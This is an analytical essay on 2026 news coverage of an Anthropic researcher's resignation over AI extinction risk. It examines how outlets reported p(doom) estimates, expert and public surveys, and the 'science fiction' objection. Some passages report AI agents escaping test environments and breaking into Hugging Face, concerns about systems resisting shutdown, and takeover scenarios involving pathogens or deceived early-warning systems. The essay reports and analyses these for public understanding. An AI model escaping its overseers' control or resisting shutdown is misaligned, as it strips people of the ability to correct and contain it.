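The Wall Street Journal broke the story of the resignation with an interview by Amrith Ramkumar, which the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted. Most of the article is Coxon's own account. He says colleagues use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame", and that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". He finds it "kind of insane" that the work happens on engineers' laptops in San Francisco rather than in a desert bunker, like the Manhattan Project. Ramkumar also covers the July incident, the bills in Congress and Anthropic's plan to sell shares at a valuation of $2 trillion. The article shows that others share Coxon's concerns and that his employer has a lot of money at stake, but it doesn't explain why anyone might think he is wrong. The next day Ramkumar explained the warnings on PBS News Hour, in *AI researcher says companies are ignoring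 catastrophic risks* (2026). The Journal followed the interview with an explainer, reprinted in Mint, that opens with Hubinger's reply, "in case anyone thought Coxon was alone".

News reports mostly attributed the claim without assessing it. The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) softened it, reporting that "some" people working on AI thought the technology "could threaten human life". *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), from the British broadcaster LBC, quoted Coxon and Marks at length but no sceptic. It also explained self-improving superintelligence as an agent's ability to find and fix problems in its own code, which makes it sound like routine maintenance. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) represented the other side with Jensen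 Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, announcing that "AGI has arrived", and with Trump administration officials opposing regulation, but neither is a reason to think the risk is small.

AFP's explainer, which the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo carried as *Doomsday tech*, covered more in less space, giving readers a mechanism, a time frame and an objection. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described how a superintelligence might wipe out humanity by spreading new pathogens or by tricking early-warning systems into starting a nuclear war. He added that people asking how it would happen are like chimpanzees asking how humans could wipe them out. He too thought that current systems were not the problem, and that human misuse was the greater risk over the next year or two. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, called the percentages "absolutely unscientific"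 and thought the situation was still controllable.

The Financial Times focused on why the companies carry on. It interviewed more than twenty researchers, investors, academics and policy people. Russell told the newspaper that competition was undoubtedly pushing companies to take shortcuts on safety. People close to the companies said that a formal agreement to cooperate might look like collusion under competition law, and that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, did not trust each other. Reporters can check these claims, unlike estimates of the odds of extinction.

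Opinion writers had more freedom. The Indian Express answered the question in its title, *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, with "get in line". It argued that people already live with nuclear weapons, heat waves and rising seas, and carry on watching television. This is a persuasive description of how people behave, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Gizmodo's *'The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All'* made a similar comparison to dispute Coxon's statement that no other human activity was so dangerous, citing greenhouse gases and a war involving the country with the most nuclear weapons.

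Mark O'Connell spent months in the 2010s with the people who first raised the alarm about AI, and he wrote in The Irish Times that he did not "buy it now any more than I did 10 years ago". He acknowledged that AI had become much more powerful and that people had tried to use Anthropic's Claude to make biological weapons. He also mentioned that Anthropic owed him several thousand dollars in a copyright settlement. His main reason for doubt was that talk of apocalypse attracts investors, but he did not identify a step in the argument that fails. If he once doubted that machines would become so capable, ten years of progress should have changed his view at least a little.

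The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* describes how its columnist began as a sceptic because he had grown up hiding under school desks in nuclear drills and had lived through several predictions of the end of the world. He asked an AI system how AI could plausibly cause human extinction, and it described recursive self-improvement, badly specified goals, and an AI that prevents war by getting rid of people. He found some of this "scarily plausible" and ended up worried, though still unconvinced.

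An AI system's answer to that question is not evidence that AI is dangerous. The model learned from text that includes decades of writing about AI risk, so it can easily repeat Bostrom's arguments. But the columnist reasonably read the argument and asked himself whether it made sense, which few news reports had given him the chance to do. He complains that the scientists "need to better explain why they are so afraid".

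Other commentators accepted the warning and argued about what should follow. A columnist in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon appealed to his fellow researchers and gave the public nothing to do. TechCentral.ie's columnist wrote that if AI kills humanity, the culprits will be the people who raced to build it. Down To Earth's *'We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans'* advised anyone who doubted that runaway AI was plausible to listen when the companies themselves raised the alarm. In *AI's "No Fate" Future*, the technology writer Siegler (2026) thought that nobody knew what would happen, including the people making the warnings. He described them as mostly junior, though Marks had said that the senior people were more worried. Siegler found this uncertainty mildly comforting, but it is no reason to put the chance of disaster near zero.

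Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but argued that it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen models the public had not. This argument works for some of the insiders' claims, because seeing an unreleased model helps a researcher judge how fast AI is improving and how well the safety methods work. It helps much less in predicting what a superintelligence would do.

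| Piece | Genre | Date in September 2026 | Who answers the claim | Implied verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal, in To Vima | Interview | 8 or 9 | Nobody | A credible witness |
| Associated Press, by Huamani | News report | 9 | Nobody (the companies did not reply) | A serious worry that others share |
| LBC | News report | Week of 7 | Nobody | Alarming |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | News report | 9 | Huang and Trump, but not on the risk itself | Insiders worried, government unmoved |
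| Axios | News with editors' comments | 9 | Unnamed critics, then the editors | Impossible to check but reckless to ignore |
| AFP, in Prothom Alo | Explainer | Week of 7 | Abbass | Possible, but the percentages mean little |
| The Financial Times, in Asharq Al-Awsat | Analysis | Week of 7 | Researchers and insiders, mainly on the race | Competition makes the danger worse |
| The New York Times, by Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity* | Analysis | By 11 | Four specialists, all doubtful or calming | One remote danger among many |
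| The Indian Express | Editorial | Undated | The newspaper | Nothing special |
| The Irish Times | Column | Undated | The columnist | Hype |
| The American Conservative | Column | Undated | The columnist, after consulting an AI | Unproven but worrying |

### What happened to the 10 per cent

Several articles misattributed Hubinger's estimate. O'Connell credited it to Coxon and wrote that Amodei had publicly agreed, but both the estimate and the public agreement came from Hubinger. Amodei's own figure, from a 2025 interview, was a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". The Tribune treated Hubinger as two people. It first cited Anthropic's unnamed head of alignment, who supposedly revealed that many executives privately put the odds above 10 per cent, and then "another Anthropic researcher" with an even starker number, though the number was the same. *I'm telling you, it's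 a hoax* (Raj, 2026) attributed the estimate to one of the researchers who had quit, but Hubinger had not quit.

The coverage also changed the time frame. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, while Hubinger's 10 per cent covered the next ten years, to 2036. Axios combined the two, reporting that three researchers warned AI "could destroy humans this decade". If Hubinger's risk were the same every year, it would be about 4.4 per cent by the end of 2030, because the chance of getting through 4.3 of the ten years would be 0.9 to the power of 0.43, or 95.6 per cent. Hubinger did not say how he spreads the risk over the years, but readers who saw "10 per cent" beside "by the end of the decade" probably got a number more than twice as high as his statement supports.

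Some reports also dropped hedges. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that if people permanently lost control of superintelligence, "most people could die". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted him accurately, but Asharq Al-Awsat rendered this in Arabic as most people "will die". Occasionally an outlet understated the warnings. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) said the researchers acknowledged only a "non-zero chance", which could mean one in a billion.

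### Asteroids, anthrax and a missing number

William Broad and Cade Metz of The New York Times tried to put the warnings in proportion by comparing AI with asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and solar eruptions, in an analysis that the Indian newspaper Business Standard reprinted. They argued that the main problem is that people struggle to keep such threats in perspective. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told them that people tolerate the risks they know and fear new ones. People worry more about flying than driving, for example, although driving is more dangerous.

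That comparison works because statisticians have counted deaths on roads and in planes and can show that the fear is misplaced. Nobody has such a count for superintelligence. Hammitt's point explains why people might exaggerate a new danger, but they can also be right to fear something new.

Broad and Metz chose examples that make AI look manageable. NASA puts the chance of an asteroid endangering human existence this century at essentially zero. They write that a gallon of anthrax, "if suitably distributed", could end human life, but that no hostile state has released it because its leaders fear retaliation. Nobody knows how to distribute a gallon of anthrax to eight billion people, and the disease does not normally spread from person to person. Deterrence also depends on an enemy that fears punishment and can be punished. People would have little to threaten an AI system with if they could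 not switch it off. Broad and Metz restrict their point to "intentional threats", but they don't discuss whether it applies to an AI system that has escaped human control.

For pandemics they cite the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that the chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic in the next hundred years was 1 in 30. They present this as a sign that scientists "peg the threat as low, if not zero". But 1 in 30 is about 3 per cent, a very high chance of losing humanity's future. That figure is also Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, and he put the chance for natural ones at 1 in 10,000.

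In the same list, Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, the highest for any single danger in the book. Broad and Metz left that figure out. Ord put nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each and an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million. By his estimates, AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics and a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, so he would side with Coxon against Gizmodo on which human activity is the most dangerous. His estimates are one philosopher's judgement and may be badly wrong. But if his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is good enough to help readers put AI in perspective, so is his 1 in 10 for AI.

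The article also omits Hubinger's figure and does not name him or Coxon. Hubinger is far more pessimistic even than Ord, since he expects at least as much risk in ten years as Ord did in a hundred. Comparing their figures would have been a fair way to suggest that Hubinger's estimate is extreme.

Broad and Metz describe the worry that future systems might resist being shut down, then write that "for now, these are hypothetical concerns". Superintelligence and extinction by AI are both hypothetical. Broad and Metz also write that when AI systems go rogue today, companies "can just shut them off". They don't mention the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, which OpenAI could have shut off if it had known what they were doing.

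The strongest sceptic the article quotes is Oren Etzioni, founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. "We are very far away," he said, adding that a virus escaping from a laboratory was a much greater worry than an AI doing so. Coxon and Russell would hardly disagree about the present. They differ from Etzioni on how long recursive self-improvement will take, and the article gives no evidence on that question. It also quotes Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford who rejects the way the discussion is framed, and Zack Korman, a security entrepreneur who thinks the worriers fit every event into an old story.

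### The president's "hoax"

Donald Trump first answered questions about AI safety that month by talking about China. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters on the Friday before Coxon resigned. Then Amodei published an essay arguing that companies should slow the development of their most powerful models so that safety work could catch up. On Monday 14 September Trump telephoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speaker. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said. "The whole thing is a hoax." Most outlets put "hoax" in the headline, including Compton (2026) in *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit*.

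International Business Times' *Trump Crashes Jensen Huang's Stage Talk* reports that Trump thought the warnings helped China and domestic opponents. He called data centres "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and wrote on his own social network that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, though he also said that "we have to be a little bit careful". Huang praised Coxon for speaking out but said that predictions about the future were "not grounded in science".

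Calling the warnings a hoax accuses the people giving them of lying, and the evidence favored them on that point. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He still had a financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI shares, but resigning lost him money and he had no obvious reason to lie. Huang's objection does not depend on anyone's honesty and is much harder to answer.

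ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax"* reported the remark alongside two polls. A University of Massachusetts poll found that 23 per cent of people approved of Trump's handling of AI and 57 per cent disapproved. A University of Maryland poll found that 85 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted a government agency to regulate and monitor AI.

During the autumn, Trump came to treat the danger from AI as real, at least in public, but his policy changed much less. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management and that his government opposed "any form of robust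 regulation", Bloomberg reported.

### Why an old claim became big news

Researchers had been saying all this for years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier resignations or joint statements since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, left Google in 2023 and put the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. Jan Leike's resignation post, when he left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, when he left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. (Huamani turned this into 100 million people, but one person can account for several views.)

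A resignation suits a news desk because it has a date, a person and a personal sacrifice, and a reporter can describe it without deciding whether the argument is correct. Editors therefore prefer Coxon's resignation to a scenario on a website, but Leike and Sharma had resigned too. The difference was that Hubinger, who was still in his job, publicly agreed with Coxon and gave a number. Axios thought this was why the story spread so quickly, and the July petition supports that explanation. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, had asked the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI. Many of them were more senior than Coxon, but their petition caused far less alarm. Its mild wording also made it less likely to be shared.

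Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not know how to make it safe. Inside an AI company, 10 per cent can express great uncertainty about something that has never happened. Ordinary readers understood the figure as they would if it came from an airline. That was reasonable, since a passenger has no reason to board a plane just because the one-in-ten estimate is rough.

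Lichtenberg's own explanation is that the public had turned against AI for other reasons. When Hinton left Google, data centres were not a political issue. Polls then showed opinion turning against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity bills. The timing fits Lichtenberg's explanation, but somebody who objects to a high electricity bill does not necessarily believe that AI threatens human extinction, and Lichtenberg offers no evidence that the people who shared Coxon's posts were those who opposed data centres.

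He also considers a less flattering explanation, the availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more. Sometimes a cascade starts for an arbitrary reason, such as which accounts happened to share a post first. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the 100 million views are no evidence of whether Coxon was right.

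Lichtenberg writes that what had changed was "not obviously the argument". But the evidence for one part of the argument had changed. When Hinton resigned in 2023, he could not point to an AI system that had escaped its makers' test environment and attacked another company. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported models breaking out of their test environments.

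## Whether the coverage is sensational and the claims extreme

Critics make two separate claims, that the articles are sensational and that the researchers' estimates are extreme compared with other people's. There is evidence on both.

### Vivid, frequent or too certain

An article can be sensational in its words or pictures, such as a metal skull with red eyes beside a story about chatbots. Newspapers can be sensational collectively by running more stories about a danger than it deserves. An article can also present a claim as more certain than the evidence allows, even in plain prose. These faults don't always occur together, and unwarranted certainty is more serious than vivid wording because it misinforms readers. Vivid wording does little harm if readers still learn how likely the danger is.

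Ross Douthat's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo is hard to classify as sensational or not. The headline and the talk of Skynet made it vivid, but Kokotajlo's caveats came early and Douthat's objections ran at length, so anyone who read past the headline learned roughly how sure Kokotajlo was. Judging whether The New York Times ran too much on the subject would require a count of articles, not just this interview.

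Broad and Metz's article in the same newspaper calmly compared AI with asteroids and anthrax, but it left out Toby Ord's figure for AI. If Ord's estimates are anywhere near right, that article misled its readers more than the vivid interview did. Understatement isn't usually called sensational, but it misrepresents a risk just as exaggeration does.

### What the alarming stories are about

Coverage did become more alarmed after ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues ran software over 49,120 sentences about AI that labels the kind of situation each sentence describes, so that a sentence containing "warn" usually gets the label "Warning". The share of Warning labels tripled in the six months after the release. Articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent of the total. Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One of them judged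 AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. (The researchers summarise the growth in coverage as tenfold, but their monthly averages, 132 articles before the release and 842 after, make it a little over sixfold.)

Not much of this alarm was clearly about extinction. The paper's example of a Warning is a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in school exams. The rest came from sentences that mention "AI risks" without specifying them. These roughly doubled, to about 30 per cent of the danger-related sentences. Some of those writers may have had extinction in mind. A vague warning is arguably worse journalism than a detailed scenario, because nobody can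 check it.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) counted the harms mentioned in English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the harms in each article, and 16,312 articles mentioned at least one. An article can count under more than one type of harm.

| Harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
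|---|---|
| Societal harms | 50.6 per cent |
| – economic harms, including job losses | 25.3 per cent |
| – deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5 per cent |
| Legal and rights harms | 32.9 per cent |
| – privacy | 13.6 per cent |
| – bias and discrimination | 13.0 per cent |
| Harms to the mind, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2 per cent |
| Abusive, sexual or violent content | 8.3 per cent |
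| Existential risk | 7.2 per cent |
| Environmental harm | 1.9 per cent |

Newspapers that reported a harm were seven times as likely to report a societal one as an existential one. The 16,312 articles came from a pool of 42,853 that the team could read, so existential risk appeared in under 3 per cent of all the AI articles. The share about extinction was smaller still, because the category includes wars and nuclear attacks that might follow from losing control of AI. The figures also can't show how much of the coverage was about war, since they don't separate it from extinction.

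The numbers are rough. GPT-4o often disagreed with the human annotators, and the team kept only the categories in which the model found at least 70 per cent of the cases the annotators had found. Paywalls and dead links blocked almost three quarters of the articles the team tried to read. The collection ends before *AI 2027* and the warnings of September 2026, when the share about existential risk was almost certainly higher. None of the content analyses discussed here covers those months.

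Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing ones, in 9.1 against 6.8 per cent of articles. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) looked more closely at how politics affects the coverage, using 12,385 articles from six countries. The articles came from the same database and period, so this is not independent confirmation. Of the study's seven risk categories, the closest to extinction covers every kind of AI failure, from errors to loss of control, and it appeared in a fifth of the American articles. Within that category, right-wing American outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-wing outlets wrote about the weaknesses of existing systems, such as guardrails that are easy to break. But the right-wing outlets contributed only about 460 articles, and they paid far more attention to misuse, including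 the fear that officials would make AI "woke".

A third study, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), examined whether newspapers are gloomy about AI in particular or gloomy in general. It used 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other subjects, published between January 2022 and September 2024 in twelve English-language newspapers from North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two AI models wrote down the moral of each story. The morals of North American AI stories leaned towards risk, greed and scepticism, and those from elsewhere towards progress, prosperity and cooperation. North American AI stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral.

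Piper and Pearman also estimated that 33.1 per cent of AI stories in the North American newspapers were negative, compared with 40.8 per cent of other stories. When they adjusted for negative tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5 points, but that adjustment may go too far. Their prompts, in the appendix, were about how the story represents AI, so a story about a dangerous AI system would score as negative because of the danger, and the adjustment would remove some of the concern the study was trying to measure. The other regions also aren't a neutral standard, since one of the two newspapers representing China was China Daily, which belongs to the Communist Party. The study counts words like privacy, fairness and trust as "caution", so it measures general wariness and can't isolate fear of extinction.

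This makes it hard to accuse newspapers of running too many extinction stories up to the autumn of 2024. But whether 7 per cent was too much or far too little depends on how likely extinction is, which is also what people disagree about when they call the researchers extreme.

### What other people estimate

In the largest survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people in 2023. It asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.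 AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further survey in 2024, but its results had not appeared by October 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts in various dangers and 89 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on short-term questions, and they worked in teams and competed for prizes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers expected the two groups to persuade each other and settle on similar numbers, but the groups mostly did not. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction before 2100 was 3 per cent among the AI experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters.

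About one participant in twenty put the risk at 37 per cent or more. The estimates also depended heavily on the definition of catastrophe. For an AI disaster before 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 per cent among the AI experts and 2.1 per cent among the superforecasters. A p(doom) of 10 per cent is therefore three times the experts' median for extinction, but slightly below their median for a disaster on that scale.

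The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them work through their differences. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent, so a middle value would represent neither group.

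These estimates offer a crude test of how much coverage the subject deserves. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of dying because of AI before 2100, applied to 8.2 billion people, gives about 31 million expected deaths, or some 420,000 a year. The AI experts' 3 per cent gives 3.3 million a year, nearly three times the roughly 1.2 million people killed on roads each year. Editors don't allot space by expected deaths, and perhaps they shouldn't, but even the superforecasters' figure justifies regular stories about the danger. It would be harder to justify the front pages of September 2026 on that figure alone, though a resignation and a public row are news in any case.

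The public appears more worried than the superforecasters, though poll questions that don't ask for a numerical probability allow only a rough comparison. Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, the week after Coxon's resignation. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Common Dreams used the combined total in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

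*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered the same poll for the website Futurism. The poll asked about the level of risk, and people who see a moderate risk may not be terrified. Another poll, of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, suggests that many aren't. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of them thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

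Concern is even easier to express than belief, since a person can be concerned because an event seems likely or because it would be terrible. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from 30 September, found that 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", but the question didn't separate these two reasons. Asked to choose, 52 per cent of the same people worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults taken from 16 to 18 September, also found more worry about misuse than about AI acting alone.

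Wording and timing can change the figures a lot. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that in March 2026, before the warnings, only 41 per cent were concerned when asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without AI being specified.

Newspapers probably influence opinion on existential risk less directly than their critics assume. Right-wing outlets wrote more about the risk, but concern grew among liberals. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The comparison is rough, because the news data stop in 2024 and cover many countries.

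The table shows where a p(doom) of 10 per cent falls in each group. It adds the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk. The organisers asked them a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event.

| Who answered | Outcome | Middle answer | Where 10 per cent falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5 per cent | Above the median, below the mean |
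| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3 per cent | About three times the median |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38 per cent | 26 times the median |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or similar disempowerment | About 50 per cent | Far below the median |
| US adults, Politico poll, September 2026 | AI destroys humanity | "Moderate" risk | Probably "moderate" or "significant" |
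| US adults, Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Future AI threatens human survival | "Somewhat concerned" | No exact place, but most people at 10 per cent would be concerned |
| US voters, The Argument, May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI | Not "likely" | With the majority who did not call it likely |

An estimate of 10 per cent is not high among insiders. The heads of the leading companies have given figures of about 10 to 25 per cent, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists two researchers who gave much higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

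Hubinger's ten-year deadline makes his number more unusual than it looks in the table. The tournament's AI experts put the lesser disaster, the death of a tenth of humanity, at 0.35 per cent by 2030 and 5 per cent by 2050. He gives a worse disaster, in less time, at least twice the probability they gave for 2050. On the published evidence he is an outlier, though the experts made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out and many may have changed their minds since.

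### Whether an unusual estimate is unreasonable

People who call a 10 per cent estimate of extinction extreme may be reacting to how extreme the outcome is. But a critic who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent is 99.9 per cent confident of survival, and ought to have reasons for that much confidence.

A median can also hide a warning. Suppose nine engineers put the chance that a bridge will collapse this year at 1 per cent, and a tenth puts it at 91 per cent. The median is 1 per cent and the mean is 10. If the town council trusts all ten equally and can't tell who is right, it should treat the chance as 10 per cent and close the bridge until it finds out what the tenth engineer saw. The same reasoning applied to the survey of AI researchers gives a figure of about 16 per cent, which is higher than Hubinger's minimum but has no deadline attached. One objection is that some people write 50 per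 cent when they mean "no idea", and a few such answers can raise a mean a lot. That is a fair reason to trust the 16 per cent figure less, but not to ignore the minority's reasons.

Agreement is stronger evidence when people have thought about the question separately. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10 per cent, and nine out of ten models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than the human researchers gave. But the models learned from much the same text, so their answers are closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones.

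Human experts disagree about the risk, and many of them haven't looked into it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts in which many respondents were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. If they studied the argument, they might raise their low estimates, or they might find it weak. Specialists in AI safety can't stand in for them, since many chose the field because they were already worried. The Harvard audience's median of about 50 per cent shows how far self-selection can push an average.

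The majority of the public isn't a good judge either. In *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, Talking Points Memo discussed the Politico poll and cautioned against treating majority opinion as a good guide to reality on this question. That applies equally to defenders of the warnings who cite the 63 per cent.

The usual argument, from automated AI research to extinction, has about five steps, and a reader can learn more by asking which of them people disagree about. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could think each step about 63 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, since 0.63 to the fifth power is about 0.1. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent corresponds to about 33 per cent a step. So a 26-fold disagreement about extinction can arise when one person thinks each step somewhat more likely than not and another thinks it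 somewhat less likely than not, and neither position is absurd.

Williams's 70 per cent figure requires a probability of about 93 per cent at each of five steps, all within three years. Even without a survey, a critic can fairly ask how anyone could be that sure of every step.

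## The objection that the scenarios are science fiction

Many critics dismiss the whole idea of extinction by AI as fiction instead of arguing that an estimate such as 10 per cent is too high. Two days after Coxon resigned, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained about "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". But he defended Coxon against people who were spreading lies about his career, and thought Coxon a good witness to what people inside the companies believe, though some of Coxon's claims were speculative or outside his expertise. In the same week the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, dismissed the danger of extinction but not the danger of reckless companies.

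"Science fiction" can stand for at least four different arguments, and a good answer to one of them may leave the others untouched.

| What the critic means | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| It resembles films | The scenarios look like stories that writers invented to entertain people. Things that look like invented stories are usually invented. | The scenarios are probably false. |
| It needs too many steps | A detailed story comes true only if every step happens. There are many steps, and each is uncertain. | The story is very unlikely to come true. |
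| It has no mechanism | A credible warning explains how the harm would come about. Nobody has explained how AI would become able to kill everyone, or why it would. | The warning is not credible. |
| Nothing could refute it | A claim deserves belief only if some observation could count against it. Believers treat every observation as support. | The claim does not deserve belief. |

### Resemblance and the absurdity heuristic

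Newspapers create some of the scenarios' resemblance to films. Douthat brought up Skynet, and The Independent printed Hawking's warning as a comment on a film. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry exploits a long history of stories about intelligent machines, so that audiences respond with awe when an insider predicts doom. That may be true of some readers, but others have seen *The Terminator* and dismiss the same prediction as entertainment, so the films could push opinion either way.

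The argument also had some influence on the films. I. J. Good published his paper on the "intelligence explosion" in 1965 and then advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film in which a computer kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. Film-makers borrow from scientists because they want plausible plots, so a resemblance to a film is weak evidence that a scientific idea is false.

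Scott Alexander attacked this kind of reasoning in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a Slate Star Codex post answering the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. Chiang thought that Silicon Valley's fear of a ruthless, ever-expanding machine was really a portrait of its own companies. Alexander showed that the same method works on anything. One could argue that Einstein's followers imagined giant stars that suck in everything around them because famous physicists attract money that could have gone to the arts, yet black holes exist. The same reply applies to O'Connell's reading of the AI apocalypse as a metaphor for capitalism. It may be a good metaphor, but that doesn't affect whether the machines will be dangerous.

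Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, named the habit behind this objection in his 2007 essay *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. The absurdity heuristic is the mental shortcut of judging a claim false because it sounds ridiculous, the reverse of judging something likely because it resembles a typical case. As the essay's title suggests, the shortcut often works but becomes a bias when it leads to wrong conclusions. For example, the idea that a hammer and a feather would fall at the same speed once sounded ridiculous, but on the Moon they do. Yudkowsky has also cited people who refuse cheap, subsidised flood insurance because they can't remember a flood.

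But absurdity is sometimes good evidence. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued this in a talk about superintelligence. He asked his audience to imagine visitors in strange robes who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. You don't need to refute their argument step by step before turning them away. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) summarises his advice as being doubly sceptical of extreme-sounding claims, then examines the argument itself in detail.

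Suppose that only one in a thousand claims that sound as strange as AI takeover turns out to be true. Evidence that is a hundred times more likely if such a claim is true than if it is false would raise the odds from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9 per cent. So Cegłowski can be right to start with a very low probability, and Yudkowsky can be right that people who stop there, without looking at the evidence, will miss the strange claims that are true.

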